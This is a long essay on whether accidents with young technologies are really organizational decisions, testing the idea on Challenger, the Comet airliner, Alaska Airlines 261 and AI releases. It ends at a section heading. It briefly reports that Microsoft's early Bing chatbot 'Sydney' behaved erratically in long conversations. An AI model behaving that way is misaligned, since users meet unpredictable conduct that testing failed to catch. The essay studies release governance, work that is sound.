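# Are technical accidents really organizational decisions? The argument tested on the Comet airliner and on AI releases

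## The three ages of safety and the claim that AI is in the first

Researchers in safety science, the study of how accidents happen and how to prevent them, often divide the field's history into three ages. Investigators blamed accidents on machines in the first age, on the people who operated the machines in the second, and on the organizations that built, ran and regulated the machines in the third. Writers on artificial intelligence have begun to borrow from this history by comparing AI today with aviation in its early decades. The comparison suggests that AI incidents, like early air crashes, come mainly from a technology that does not yet work reliably. Whether that is right depends on the facts about AI incidents and on what exactly the three ages are a history of.

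### From machines to operators to management

In 1998, the safety researchers Andrew Hale and Jan Hovden described the three ages of safety as those of technology, human factors (the study of how people perceive, decide and act when they work with equipment) and safety management. According to Waterson, Jenkins and colleagues in *'Remixing Rasmussen'*, the goal of the third was to understand management better, particularly safety "culture" and "climate", the habits and attitudes toward danger that people in a workplace share.

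Erik Hollnagel, a Danish safety researcher, later added dates and accidents to the scheme. In his lecture slides *Resilience Engineering* (2010), he credits Hale and Hovden and dates the age of technology from the Industrial Revolution to 1979. Its landmarks include the American Railroad Safety Appliance Act of 1893 and the introduction of fault tree analysis in 1961. In this method, an engineer starts from an unwanted event, such as an explosion, and works backwards through the combinations of component failures that could cause it. Safety in this period meant finding the part that would break. *Safety management practices have changed significantly over time*, a short history by the Australian nuclear regulator ARPANSA, sums up the outlook as "if the technology is safe, then we will be safe".

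The end of this confidence is usually dated to 28 March 1979, when a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania, and the reactor lost cooling water. The operators misread the state of the plant and cut back the emergency supply, and the core partly melted. The meltdown surprised engineers, who had carried out risk assessments and fitted safety systems. The presidential commission that investigated, quoted by ARPANSA, found "people-related problems and not equipment problems". Designers turned to control rooms and procedures, and tried to build plants in which one person's slip could not cause a disaster.

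Two accidents in 1986 usually mark the next shift. The space shuttle *Challenger* broke up after launch in January, and a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded in April. The commission on *Challenger* criticized managers for tending to keep potentially serious problems to themselves, and after Chernobyl the International Atomic Energy Agency called for a "nuclear safety culture". Waterson and colleagues add the 1987 capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge and the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail collision to the accidents that moved researchers' attention from individual error toward the organization. In this organizational age, safety managers came to see a broken part or an operator's mistake as a symptom of problems higher up, such as poor leadership.

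ARPANSA counts a fourth age, which began after the loss of the shuttle *Columbia* in 2003. It takes a systems approach, in which safety depends on how people, rules and technology are controlled as a whole, and no part is safe or unsafe alone. Hollnagel's slides date the third age from the same accident, although Hale and Hovden had announced that age five years earlier.

### What caused accidents, and what investigators looked for

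Accounts of the three ages disagree over dates, but the larger problem is that they are unclear about what the dates divide. The dates could separate periods in which accidents had different causes, or periods in which investigators looked for different causes, and most accounts mix the two. Hollnagel's 2014 book, which Darby (2014) reviews in *Right Flight*, describes a first age in which "the dominant threats to safety came from the technology that was used", which is a statement about causes. The same passage adds that people had not yet learned how to analyse risks systematically, which is a statement about the analysts. ARPANSA likewise writes that most early accidents came from failing technology, and in the next sentence describes the focus of safety management.

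The causal version has a sensible mechanism. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an industry has 100 accidents a year, 80 from broken parts and 20 from operators' mistakes. Engineers then cut the accidents from broken parts from 80 to 10. Thirty accidents remain, and operators account for two thirds of them although they make no more mistakes than before. Something like this surely happened with boilers, railway couplings and aircraft engines. It would explain why human error became more visible as hardware improved, and why a young technology should have a high proportion of mechanical accidents.

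But the accidents that supposedly separate the ages do not mark changes in what causes accidents. In the passage Darby quotes, Hollnagel lists the collision of two Boeing 747s at Tenerife among the events that ended the second age. That collision happened in March 1977, two years before Three Mile Island, which is supposed to have begun the second age. It can only have helped end that age because people later reinterpreted it.

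Explanations of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island have changed in a similar way. The National Academies, the American scientific advisory body, explain that it was "natural" for the nuclear industry and its regulator to look at the interface between operator and plant, because human factors specialists had historically worked there. The same text also argues that errors in managing or regulating an organization can degrade safety just as a badly designed control panel can. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) groups the accident with *Challenger* and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as an example of how institutions drift toward failure. Investigators now ask different questions about the same valve and operators, and they tend to find the kinds of cause that their methods equip them to find.

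The three ages are better read as a history of which causes people paid attention to than of what caused accidents, and the scheme's own users lean toward that reading when they are careful. Hollnagel writes that "the attribution of causes has changed", and *Safety management* describes Hale and Hovden's ages as stages in the development of safety thinking. The technical age, then, is the period in which people explained accidents mainly by faults in machines and materials. The ages don't establish whether those faults were the main causes. Even as a history of attention, the scheme is rough. Hollnagel's timeline places H. W. Heinrich's *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931) in the age of technology, but Heinrich put most of the blame for industrial accidents on workers' unsafe acts.

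Someone who places AI in the technical age may mean that its accidents come mostly from faulty models, or only that its researchers mostly study models. The second could be true even if the first were false, and would then be a criticism of the researchers. Critics of the idea of a technical age can't sensibly deny that engineers spent decades studying boilers and cracked metal, but they can argue that the organizations in charge played a part in those accidents.

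### AI as a young technology with defective models

The claim is that AI is a young technology whose incidents come mainly from defects in models, as early jet accidents came from defects in airframes. Management and regulation will, on this view, become the weak point later, once the models are sound. Hardly anyone argues all of this in print. It is mostly implied, and a reader has to assemble it from writers who each hold part of it and might not accept the whole.

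Higgins (2025), an air safety researcher, writes in *What the AI industry could learn from airlines on safety* that today's AI industry resembles the early and much less safe years of flying. The article criticizes AI companies for working on safety separately and waiting for something to go wrong. It proposes an organizational remedy, a body like the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, which since 1997 has brought industry, labor and government together to look for hazards in shared data. Higgins does not say that model defects cause most AI incidents.

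Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern machine learning, comes closer to the claim. A forum post, *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, quotes him comparing present worries about superhuman AI with worries about turbojet safety in 1920, and predicting that AI will become safe as cars and airplanes did, by "iterative refinement". On this view, engineers make the machine safer with each version. But he was talking about systems that did not yet exist, not about what causes incidents with existing ones.

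The claim about defects comes from other writers. Arnold and Toner (2021), in *AI Accidents*, trace the danger to machine learning itself, which they call powerful in many ways but "profoundly fragile in others", so that even the most advanced tools can fail unpredictably and bring down the systems around them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) similarly defines accidents as unintentional failures that happen although developers have good intentions and follow reasonable safety practices. Accepting that definition means excusing the developers before examining any case. The paper applies it inconsistently, since it also lists inadequate testing as a source of accidents and criticizes AI companies for the "move fast and break things" habits of consumer software.

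The best support for the claim comes from particular failures. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* discusses a tool made by Epic, a hospital software supplier, to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model learned partly from records of whether the patient's doctor had already ordered antibiotics against sepsis, so it relied on a consequence of the diagnosis it was supposed to predict. This information was available during testing, when the records were complete, but not at the bedside, where nobody had yet made the diagnosis. The essay also cites "Sydney", an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that behaved erratically in long conversations. Testing missed this failure, though it looks obvious in hindsight.

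In both cases the problem was what a model had learned. The comparison with airframes is strongest here, and AI may even be the harder case. An aircraft designer chooses the thickness of the skin and the shape of the windows directly, whereas an AI developer chooses data and a training method and then has to find out what behavior they produced.

According to StationLM's summary of a policy podcast, the AI researcher Stephen Casper says that every kind of AI failure has a point beyond which better technical safeguards bring diminishing returns, because human or institutional failures have come to dominate the risk. This is how the sequence of ages might apply to AI, and the reasoning is the same as in the example of the parts and the operators. It supports the claim that AI is in the first age only if AI has not yet reached that point, and Casper does not say in this remark whether it has.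 The New Lines Institute (2026), a think tank, holds that machine learning still falls short of the engineering standard of airplanes and nuclear plants, but it already calls the burden "technical as much as it is organizational".

The claim that AI incidents come mainly from defects in models is plausible, but nobody has shown it to be true, and counting incidents does not settle it. The AI Incident Database, a public repository of reports about harm involving AI systems, held 5,499 reports on 1,366 distinct incidents in March 2026, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). One of the schemes for classifying these incidents sorts them by technical cause, such as insufficient training data or drift in the patterns the model learned, so a tally based on it would show technical causes regardless of what happened inside the company. Most of the evidence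 for the entries comes from the press, and *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) reports a common criticism that media accounts lack sufficient technical detail. Since the database began inviting responses to its entries, only 5.8% of new incidents have received one. Because the records often lack the detail needed to establish what the model did, they will rarely be enough to establish what its developer knew.

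The evidence on attention is much better, and it comes from the claim's opponents. In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) objects that the International AI Safety Report, written by 96 experts, treats safety chiefly as a problem for technical fixes and confuses the safety of a system with the reliability of a model. Dobbe finds this unsurprising in a field dominated by computer scientists, because new technologies have often needed decades to develop mature safety practices. Barkett and colleagues similarly complain that work on AI risk has focused far more on what the systems can do than on the institutions that build them. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) calls the organizational errors behind past disasters "unlearned lessons" for AI.

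Incident analysts have begun to look beyond technical causes. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) calls for them to identify technical, organizational and contextual factors, but describes such analysis as still nascent. One of its examples of current work uses language models to draw up fault trees, a method from 1961, from incident reports. *What Will Be AI's Challenger Disaster* (2025) argues that AI has not yet had the public catastrophe that would force a complete rethinking of its safety standards. So AI is probably in its technical age, in the sense that attention is mostly on technical causes. The critics see this as a reason to start looking at organizations, but if the claim they oppose is right, the technical focus is reasonable because that is where the problems are.

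### The Comet and the release decision

The de Havilland Comet, the standard example of an early jet with a defective airframe, was a British aircraft that in 1952 became the first jet airliner to carry paying passengers. The FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1* recounts that a Comet fell into the sea off the Italian island of Elba in January 1954, killing all 35 people aboard. Another broke up over the Mediterranean three months later. Engineers then put a whole Comet through repeated cycles of cabin pressure until, according to the University of Houston, a crack appeared near a cabin window and quickly spread. This pointed to metal fatigue, the growth of cracks under repeated loads.

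A technical explanation of an accident cites a property of the machine, such as the crack in the Comet. For an AI model, the property might be a learned behavior. An organizational explanation cites how a company, regulator or other body decided, tested or supervised. The Comet's failure can also be explained this way, because the aircraft could not have broken up with passengers aboard unless somebody had put it into service. Putting a machine into service, or keeping it there, is a decision to operate. An AI developer's decision to operate is a release decision, which it takes when it makes a model or an update available to users, as Microsoft did when it opened Sydney to the public. The reply to the claim about AI is that the technical age was never a period of purely technical causes, because an organization always chose to put the unproven machine into service.

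## The argument that choosing to operate is an organizational cause

The argument has four premises:

1. A machine harms no one until somebody puts it into use.
2. Putting it into use is a decision, and the organization that takes the decision also chose the design targets and the tests.
3. Without the decision the accident would not have happened, so the decision is a cause of the accident.
4. Of all the causes of the accident, the decision matters most.

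### What the premises establish

The first premise is close to true by definition. Testing a machine counts as using it, so injuries in factories and on test flights are not exceptions. A company that runs an unreleased AI model internally is also using it.

The second premise fits less neatly because several organizations often make separate decisions. In aviation, a manufacturer designs the aircraft, a regulator approves it and an airline flies it. AI is often similar. Epic built the sepsis tool, but hospitals chose to use it. The premise is better supported for design targets. *Unsafe at any AUC* discusses a model that helped allocate care to high-risk patients in the United States. Its developers used the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. Black patients spend far less on care than white patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated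 their needs. The developers had been worried about bias but still missed this. Better predictions of cost would not have fixed the problem, because the fault was the choice of cost as the target.

The third premise rests on whether the accident would still have happened without the decision. No accident in service would have happened without a decision to operate. But the defect in the machine was also necessary, and so were many things that nobody would bother to mention, such as the passengers' decision to travel. Choosing one of these necessary conditions as "the" cause, which philosophers call causal selection, requires a further argument. The fourth premise states a choice of this kind but gives no argument for it.

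People who accept the premises may conclude that there was a decision to operate, that the decision was a cause of the accident, or that it was an organizational failure. An organizational failure is a decision or practice that fell short of what one could reasonably expect with the knowledge of the time. The first two premises establish that there was a decision, and the third establishes that it was a cause. They can't establish a failure, because none of them is about what the organization knew or what a competent organization would have done in its place. The fourth premise doesn't help, because even the most important cause of an accident need not be a mistake.

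The arthritis drug Vioxx shows the difference between a decision that causes harm and one that is a failure. *Organizational disasters* (Choo, 2008) reports that more than 80 million patients took the drug after 1999. In 2000, a medical journal published a trial by the manufacturer, Merck, in which patients on Vioxx were four times as likely to have a heart attack or stroke as patients on a competing drug, naproxen. Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart, dismissed later studies as flawed, and kept selling Vioxx until September 2004, after another trial had found twice as many heart attacks and strokes as with a placebo. Merck's decisions to start selling the drug and to keep selling it in 2002 both caused harm. To show that only the later decision was a failure, a critic has to point to what Merck had learned in between, because Merck chose to sell the drug both times.

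### How decisions lead to accidents

Most of the theory behind the argument comes from four researchers, whose claims are more careful than the argument itself. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, accepts something very like the first premise. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, she, Dulac and colleagues write that the best way for a chemical plant to avoid harming its neighbors is for nobody to build or operate it. But they don't conclude that whoever operates a plant is at fault. Not building the plant would mean producing no chemicals, and a space agency that put safety before everything else would never launch anything, so managers have to decide how much risk to accept.

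Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. Engineers and managers first state what must never happen, such as the power being on while an access door is open. They then work out who or what prevents it at each level, from the equipment up to company management and the regulator. An accident means some of these controls were missing or too weak.

The theory can explain accidents in which nothing broke. The legs of NASA's Mars Polar Lander produced spurious signals when they unfolded during descent, as the engineers had expected. The software interpreted the signals as a landing and shut down the engines too early. Every component had worked as specified, but the designers had not accounted for how the legs and the software would interact. Leveson considers it more useful to ask what controls a system should operate under than whether to operate it, and answering that question does not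 require ranking one cause above the rest.

James Reason, a British psychologist, explained how a decision made years earlier and far away can contribute to an accident. Reason (1990), in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, separates active failures, the mistakes of pilots or control room staff that do immediate damage, from latent failures. These are decisions by designers, managers or regulators that do no harm until they combine with a technical fault or somebody's mistake. In Reason's best-known picture, a system's defenses are slices of Swiss cheese, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Reason calls each contributing factor "necessary but singly insufficient". That supports counting the decision to operate as a cause, but not ranking it above the other factors, which are just as necessary.

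Reason also cited an analysis by an American nuclear industry body, which found 387 root causes in 180 significant events from 1983 and 1984. It classed 52% of the causes as human performance problems, 33% as design deficiencies and 7% as manufacturing deficiencies. Reason added the three together and concluded that at least 92% of the causes were man-made, and that operators had initiated only about 8%. But another analyst could have classed the design and manufacturing deficiencies, 40% of the causes, as technical. People design and build every machine, so an analyst who counts every design fault as man-made will always arrive at a high figure. The second premise turns technical causes into organizational ones in the same way.

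Reason later spoke of latent "conditions" instead of latent failures or errors. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) traces the new term to John Wreathall, a nuclear engineer who worked with him. Wreathall argued that a decision can create a dangerous condition without being an error. Reason's mature theory therefore already allows a decision to be a cause without being a failure.

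In other accidents the decision is hard to find. The Danish researcher Jens Rasmussen argued that working practices drift toward the limit of what is safe, and sometimes past it, because people look for the easiest way to work and managers push for lower costs.

In *Why we need new accident models*, Dekker describes such a drift at Alaska Airlines, whose Flight 261 crashed off California in 2000. A screw and nut in the tail moved the horizontal stabilizer, which keeps the aircraft level, and the thread that held them together failed. In the 1960s the manufacturer had recommended greasing the screw every 300 to 350 flight hours. The airline's interval was 700 hours in 1985, 1,000 in 1987, 1,200 in 1991, 1,600 in 1994 and, from 1996, eight months, or about 2,550 hours. The interval between wear checks also grew, with the regulator's agreement, from the manufacturer's recommended 3,600 hours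 to about 9,550. Each extension was small and saved money, and according to Dekker, nobody broke a rule.

The "decision" in the second premise stands for decades of small adjustments by an airline, a manufacturer and a regulator. That doesn't excuse the three organizations. Dekker also reports that nobody required the mechanics to record how much wear they measured. An airline that keeps extending an inspection interval without keeping the measurements can't tell whether the longer interval is safe, and it was reasonable to expect the airline to see that at the time. If this was an organizational failure, it was in the practice of extending intervals without those records, which no single decision to fly the aircraft would reveal.

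Barry Turner, a British sociologist, comes closest to explaining why an organizational cause might also count as an organizational failure. According to Choo's summary, Turner studied 84 British government accident inquiry reports published over eleven years and found that disasters develop over long "incubation periods" in which people miss the warnings. This happens because they start from wrong assumptions, can't piece together information that is scattered or buried among irrelevant material, or are reluctant to fear the worst. Turner called such disasters "failures of foresight". If the relevant information was already inside the organization, it is much easier to argue that the organization should have acted on it.

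But Turner studied only disasters. Organizations that never had one may also have had many unread warnings, but the government did not hold inquiries into those organizations. The investigators also already knew the outcome, which made the important memo easy to pick out, an effect psychologists call hindsight bias. Turner's work shows that missed warnings commonly precede disasters, but not how often missed warnings lead to one.

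### The night before the Challenger launch

The launch of the space shuttle *Challenger* on 28 January 1986 is the best case for the argument, because engineers at Morton Thiokol, the contractor that made the shuttle's two solid rocket boosters, had advised against it the night before. A pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint between the boosters' segments, the second as a backup. The complete technical explanation is that the rings failed to seal a joint in the cold on the morning of the launch, and hot gas escaped.

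The organizational explanation is largely about a teleconference that began at 8:15 in the evening and linked 34 people in Utah, Florida and Alabama. The forecast temperatures were lower than those of any previous launch. Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting until it was at least 53 degrees Fahrenheit, the temperature of the coldest launch so far, which had also done the most damage to the O-rings. Thiokol had never before recommended against a launch. Managers at the Marshall Space Flight Center, the NASA center in charge of the boosters, angrily challenged the analysis, and some of the engineers' own charts contradicted the 53-degree limit. Thiokol's staff left the line to confer, and four of their managers reversed the recommendation without the engineers. The managers at Marshall asked whether anyone had more to say, and nobody spoke.

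President Reagan appointed a commission under William Rogers to investigate. Vaughan (2024), in *System Effects, Failure, and Repair*, reports that the commission found questionable decisions by middle managers. They had gone ahead with the launch after the engineers' protest, apparently breaking safety rules about passing such information up the hierarchy. NASA had also launched repeatedly in earlier years, knowing that flights were damaging the O-rings. The press concluded that managers had known the launch was risky and had broken the rules to keep to the schedule.

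Diane Vaughan, a sociologist who studied the commission's archive, rejects that conclusion. When the O-rings first came back damaged, in 1981, engineers at NASA and Thiokol analyzed the problem, believed they had fixed it and judged the risk acceptable. The damage returned on later flights, and they accepted a little more each time because tests indicated that the second ring would hold if the first one failed. Vaughan uses the term "normalization of deviance" for this process, in which people come to see results that depart from the design as normal. The shuttle was an experimental vehicle and every part produced surprises, so each of these judgments looked routine.

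In Vaughan's account, the people on the teleconference also followed the rules, including the unwritten ones. NASA expected quantitative evidence for every recommendation. Thiokol's engineers had prepared their charts in a hurry, because the ground crew would start fueling the shuttle at half past midnight, and never went through the full set together. When the managers criticized the data, the engineers had no more evidence to offer and deferred to the hierarchy. Nobody could see the other rooms, so people in Florida and Alabama did not know that Thiokol's engineers still objected, and the engineers did not know that many people at the other sites agreed with them and were getting ready to cancel the launch.

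On either account the decision to launch was a cause of the accident. The commission's findings also support calling it a failure, since managers apparently broke safety rules. Vaughan's account makes it harder to say that the managers failed, but it hardly clears NASA, because an organization can also fail by having bad rules. Vaughan writes that delay was out of the question unless data clearly showed a serious threat to safety. No shuttle had ever flown in such cold, so no flight could have supplied those data. The engineers had named the right component and the right condition, and NASA could have waited for warmer weather. Many of the people who heard the warning privately agreed with it, yet the procedure still let the launch go ahead. Even in 1986, one could reasonably have expected a better procedure.

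The evidence for an organizational failure is the warning and how people responded to it. NASA's decision to launch is not, by itself, further evidence. *Unsafe at any AUC* cites Vaughan's work, but introduces disasters such as *Challenger* by saying that the hazards were "well-known beforehand but not acted upon". This simplifies Vaughan's finding that the engineers and managers knew about the damage, but most of them had come to believe, on the basis of tests, that it was safe.

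### From space shuttles to AI models

Roel Dobbe, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, has done much to extend the argument to AI. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies seven of Leveson's lessons to systems that use machine learning. One of its cases is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The car's automated system failed to recognize the pedestrian, and the test driver, who was supposed to take over in such a situation, was looking at a phone.

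The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, named the driver's conduct as the probable cause. It also found that Uber had inadequate procedures for assessing risk, supervised its test drivers ineffectively, and lacked adequate ways to counter the complacency that sets in when people monitor an automated system. These findings about how Uber ran its tests support a verdict of organizational failure, but the board could not have reached them just by noting that Uber had put the car on the road.

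Dobbe goes further in a 2025 reply to the International AI Safety Report, arguing that once developers know a model malfunctions in a certain way, the malfunction is foreseeable to them, even if ordinary users could not have expected it. In Dobbe's view, those who develop or deploy the system are then responsible for preventing the harm. Dobbe adds that in many safety-critical settings the more logical choice may be not to use general-purpose AI at all, which treats operating the system as an option that an organization can decline.

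The standard is reasonable, but applying it depends heavily on how specifically one describes the malfunction. Every developer of language models knows that the models sometimes produce false statements. If knowing this were enough to make a release an organizational failure, every release of a language model would be one, and the term couldn't distinguish careless releases from careful ones. Dobbe avoids this problem by looking at the setting. Weather models make mistakes too, but airlines use them safely because pilots receive fresh measurements and train for sudden changes in the weather. So whether an organization was right to deploy an unreliable model depends on what it had in place to catch the errors.

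Dan Hendrycks and colleagues also list organizational risks among the main ways AI could cause a catastrophe. Since 2025, other writers have moved from listing such risks to asking which features of a company make a bad release likely. Barkett and colleagues have taken up Vaughan's idea of normalized deviance. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) lists warning signs, such as safety reviewers who can't veto a release, staff whose targets reward shipping, and research on harms that has to go through the legal or public relations department. It asks what use a safety test is if the leadership routinely releases products that fail it. The same article describes how Silicon Valley Bank's risk department ran a stress test, found that the bank was vulnerable to rising interest rates, and responded by changing the assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, the bank had to sell bonds at a loss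 because rates had risen, and it collapsed.

The article also includes a more encouraging precedent: site reliability engineering, the discipline at large technology companies responsible for keeping online services running. Its teams set limits in advance on how much a service may fail, and when a service exceeds its limit, it becomes acceptable to delay new features. Executives can usually overrule the teams, but companies deliberately make this difficult, and it leads to a formal review. Software companies can evidently agree to rules that constrain them before a release. They do this to limit outages, which cost them money. According to the article, though, pressure will have to come from outside where safety conflicts with a company's interests.

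This newer work is more useful than the argument alone because an outsider with access could check, before any accident, whether a company's safety reviewers have a veto. There is still little evidence that these features lead to AI accidents. *Unsafe at any AUC* documents the old disasters in some detail, but for AI it relies mostly on general descriptions of the industry and a handful of cases.

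### The trouble with "always"

Organizations decided to operate every machine that had an accident in service, but they also decided to operate every machine that never had one, so the decision to operate doesn't help us identify which organizations to worry about. NASA had launched shuttles 24 times before *Challenger*'s last flight, and each time somebody decided to go ahead. The decision to launch is part of why the crew died, but it can't explain why the accident happened on the 25th launch and not on the tenth. To explain that, we have to include the cold, the rubber seals and the teleconference.

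Explaining the difference requires comparing organizations that had accidents with similar ones that did not. Vaughan tries this with NASA and the American air traffic control system. Both have long been short of government money and work to tight schedules, but NASA lost two shuttles while the controllers have kept air traffic safe. Vaughan points to the controllers' union, their open arguments with each other and with management, and their legal right since the 1990s to help design the technology they use. NASA's hierarchy, by contrast, left its contractor's engineers out of the final decision.

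The comparison is instructive, but it doesn't separate the effect of the organization from that of the technology. As Vaughan says, the shuttle was experimental, whereas controllers direct standardized airplanes. Leveson and colleagues attribute the safety of air traffic control to its design, which divides the sky into separate sectors and keeps aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct their mistakes. Technology may therefore explain part of the difference in safety, but two cases aren't enough to show how much.

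The word "always" causes a second difficulty. If the search for causes can go back from the O-ring to the decision to launch, it can also go further. Thiokol's managers were working to a schedule. NASA's leaders had set an ambitious launch rate because they had won approval for the shuttle by promising Congress that it would practically pay for itself. They made that promise because Congress would no longer fund NASA as generously as it had during Apollo. Each of these steps passes the same test as the decision to launch, since without it the accident would probably not have happened.

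Rasmussen observed that analysts stop at an event that looks familiar, seems a reasonable explanation and has a known remedy. An engineer may stop at the O-ring and a sociologist at the hierarchy, each for good professional reasons. Reason (2000), in *Human error*, treats the mistakes of front-line staff as consequences of "upstream" factors in the organization. By the same logic, a manager's decision to operate is a consequence of factors further upstream, so it is not a natural place to stop either.

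A deeper investigation will nearly always turn up more latent conditions, whether or not they made much difference. Reason saw this danger, and in 1997 he warned that "the pendulum may have swung too far" toward causes distant in time and place from the accident (quoted in Larouzee and Le Coze). Young, Shorrock and colleagues (2004) wrote in *Who moved my (Swiss) cheese?* that investigations based on Reason's model can turn into "a desperate witch-hunt for the latent offenders" when the main factor may have been an ordinary human error. The same could happen with AI if investigators assumed that every harmful output resulted from a bad decision by an executive.

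Reason had already proposed a way to test the theory. He wrote that the comparison between latent failures and dormant diseases would be worthless if people could find the failures only by looking back from a particular accident. Researchers would have to name general signs of an unhealthy organization in advance, and then show that organizations with those signs have more accidents. Choosing to operate the machine cannot be one of these signs, because every organization that operates anything has made that choice. Lacking an independent safety veto could be one, because researchers can check whether organizations without a veto have more accidents.

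A good reply is that people can change decisions. Rubber stiffens in the cold, but NASA could have waited for a warmer day. On this view the decision matters most for prevention, even if it is no more of a cause than the rubber was. There is some evidence that examining decisions is useful. When Leveson and colleagues modeled NASA's program to return astronauts to the Moon, they found that rushing development made the design much less safe and shortened the schedule by less than 2%, because hurried work had to be redone. This surprised managers who had expected to save much more time. The result came from a simulation, but it gave them a reason to drop a harmful policy before it led to an accident.

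The reply justifies studying decisions to operate, but it doesn't make them failures, or the only or easiest things for people to change. After the *Challenger* accident, NASA changed the shuttle's booster joint more thoroughly than the way it made decisions. It redesigned the joint, and no later shuttle was lost to it. It also made many changes to its organization. Then in 2003, 17 years after *Challenger*, a piece of insulating foam struck the wing of *Columbia* during launch. Foam had hit shuttles before, and NASA had come to treat the damage as a maintenance matter. Engineers asked several times for satellite photographs of the wing, and managers turned them down. *Columbia* broke up on its return with seven people aboard, and the investigators concluded that NASA had not fixed the organizational causes of the *Challenger* accident.

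## How the Comet was designed, tested and approved for service

The Comet is a harder case for the argument than *Challenger*, which flew after engineers had advised against it. At the public inquiry into the Comet losses, nobody suggested that any party had willfully ignored a danger or run an unnecessary risk. Lord Cohen, a senior British judge, held the inquiry in the autumn of 1954 with three expert assessors. The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955) contains their findings and a long account of what the manufacturer, de Havilland, chose to do and why.

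### A light aircraft for thin air

De Havilland had built only military aircraft during the war. Afterwards it chose to make a jet airliner rather than another conventional one, because it already knew jets from its fighters and hoped to get ahead. Design work began in September 1946. On 21 January 1947, the airline BOAC and the British government agreed to buy Comets without waiting for a prototype, so the factory could start preparing at once. The first prototype flew in July 1949. BOAC began trial flights in April 1951 and started carrying paying passengers on 2 May 1952.

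The Comet was ordered before it existed, so the buyer and the manufacturer committed themselves before they knew what they were getting. That might suggest an organizational cause for the accidents, but the early order helps explain why Comets were in service in 1952, not why they broke. More than five years passed between the order and the first passengers, and nothing in the court's findings suggests that de Havilland dropped a test to meet a delivery date.

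To carry enough passengers far enough to make money at jet speeds, the Comet had to cruise above 35,000 feet, twice as high as other airliners, and its structure had to be as light as possible. These requirements conflicted, because the outside air is thinner at greater heights, so the cabin air pushes harder on the walls and they need to be stronger. The Comet's working pressure (P), the difference between cabin and outside air pressure in normal flight, was 8.25 pounds per square inch, about 50% more than was usual at the time.

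The wall that held this pressure was aluminum alloy sheet, 0.036 inches thick along the windows and 0.028 inches thick over most of the rest, on a fuselage 10 feet 3 inches across, according to *Behaviour of Skin Fatigue Cracks at the Corners of Windows* (Atkinson, Winkworth and Norris, 1962). In a plain tube, the stress around the circumference is the pressure times the radius divided by the thickness, which comes to about 14,000 pounds per square inch for the thicker sheet and 18,000 for the thinner. The alloy broke at about 65,000, so a plain tube would have had a large margin of strength. But a cabin needs windows, doors and hatches. The load that the missing metal would have carried goes around each opening and concentrates at the corners, where Atkinson and colleagues put the stress at two to three times the level elsewhere in the fuselage.

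The light structure was a cause in the sense that a thicker skin would have lowered the stress, and after the accidents de Havilland promised to use one. But every aircraft could be built heavier. The Comet's light cabin is evidence of an organizational failure only if the designers should have known it was too light, which depends on how they checked its strength.

### Tests instead of calculations

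De Havilland tested the Comet's cabin more thoroughly than the rules required. Under British and international rules, a cabin had to withstand one and a third times its working pressure (P) without permanent deformation, which for the Comet meant about 11 pounds per square inch, and 2P without breaking. De Havilland designed the cabin for 2.5P and tested it to 2P, partly because windows, doors and hatches were known to be a serious risk, and partly because it believed that a cabin that survived 2P undamaged would not fail from fatigue in service. The Air Registration Board, which wrote the technical rules for British civil aircraft and advised the minister on their certificates, believed this too.

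The idea had a reasonable basis. Metal can bear a load many times if the stress is far below what would break it at once, so a cabin that is nowhere near breaking at 2P should last a long time at P. This reasoning fails when the stress is uneven. Aluminum alloy stretches before it breaks, so if one small spot carries too much load, it stretches a little and the metal around it takes over some of the load. The cabin then passes the test, although a fatigue crack can still start at that spot.

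Metal fatigue was already known when the Comet was designed. *Common Comet Misconceptions and Collaborative Contribution to Safety* (2017), by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, dates the first article on it to 1837. According to Time's *The Fate of Yoke Peter*, counsel for the Crown opened the inquiry by citing Nevil Shute's novel *No Highway*, in which a scientist predicts that metal fatigue will make an airliner crash. But Wanhill, Molent and Barter write that aircraft designers in the 1930s had concentrated on static strength, the ability to bear a load once, and had given little or no thought to fatigue.

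This changed for wings between 1949 and 1951, after some transport aircraft had suffered unexpectedly early failures. De Havilland worked closely with the Royal Aircraft Establishment (RAE), the government's aviation laboratory at Farnborough, to test the Comet's wing under repeated loads. The rules required no similar tests for the cabin. A wing bends in every gust, whereas a cabin goes through one large change of pressure per flight, so the cabin seemed much less likely to wear out.

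De Havilland calculated that the stress near the corners of the windows, averaged over 2 or 3 inches of skin, was 28,000 pounds per square inch. This was less than half the stress that would break the alloy, which suggested that the cabin would pass a test at 2P. The designers did not try to calculate the peak stress at the edge of the window because they didn't consider any method of doing so reliable. They preferred to build a specimen and load it.

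A panel about 3 feet square with a window in it withstood nearly 20 pounds per square inch. The company also built two sections of cabin, a 26-foot section running back from the nose and a 24-foot section from the middle. It loaded the front section about 30 times to pressures between P and 2P, and 2,000 more times to slightly more than P. The engineers did this to show that the cabin would hold pressure, not to measure its resistance to fatigue, but it added to their confidence.

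The engineers made little use of strain gauges, fine wires glued to the metal that show how far it stretches, so they had no measurement of the peak stress at the corners. The specimens also differed from a real cabin. The panel sat on a stiff steel box. The front section was open at the back and had to be closed with a stiff bulkhead, which restrained the skin around it, including near the windows that later mattered. The section also had fewer windows than a finished Comet. The assessors could not tell whether the bulkheads had made the test sections stronger or weaker than the same parts of a complete cabin. These were real weaknesses because the program relied on tests to make up for uncertain calculations.

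### The fatigue test of 1953

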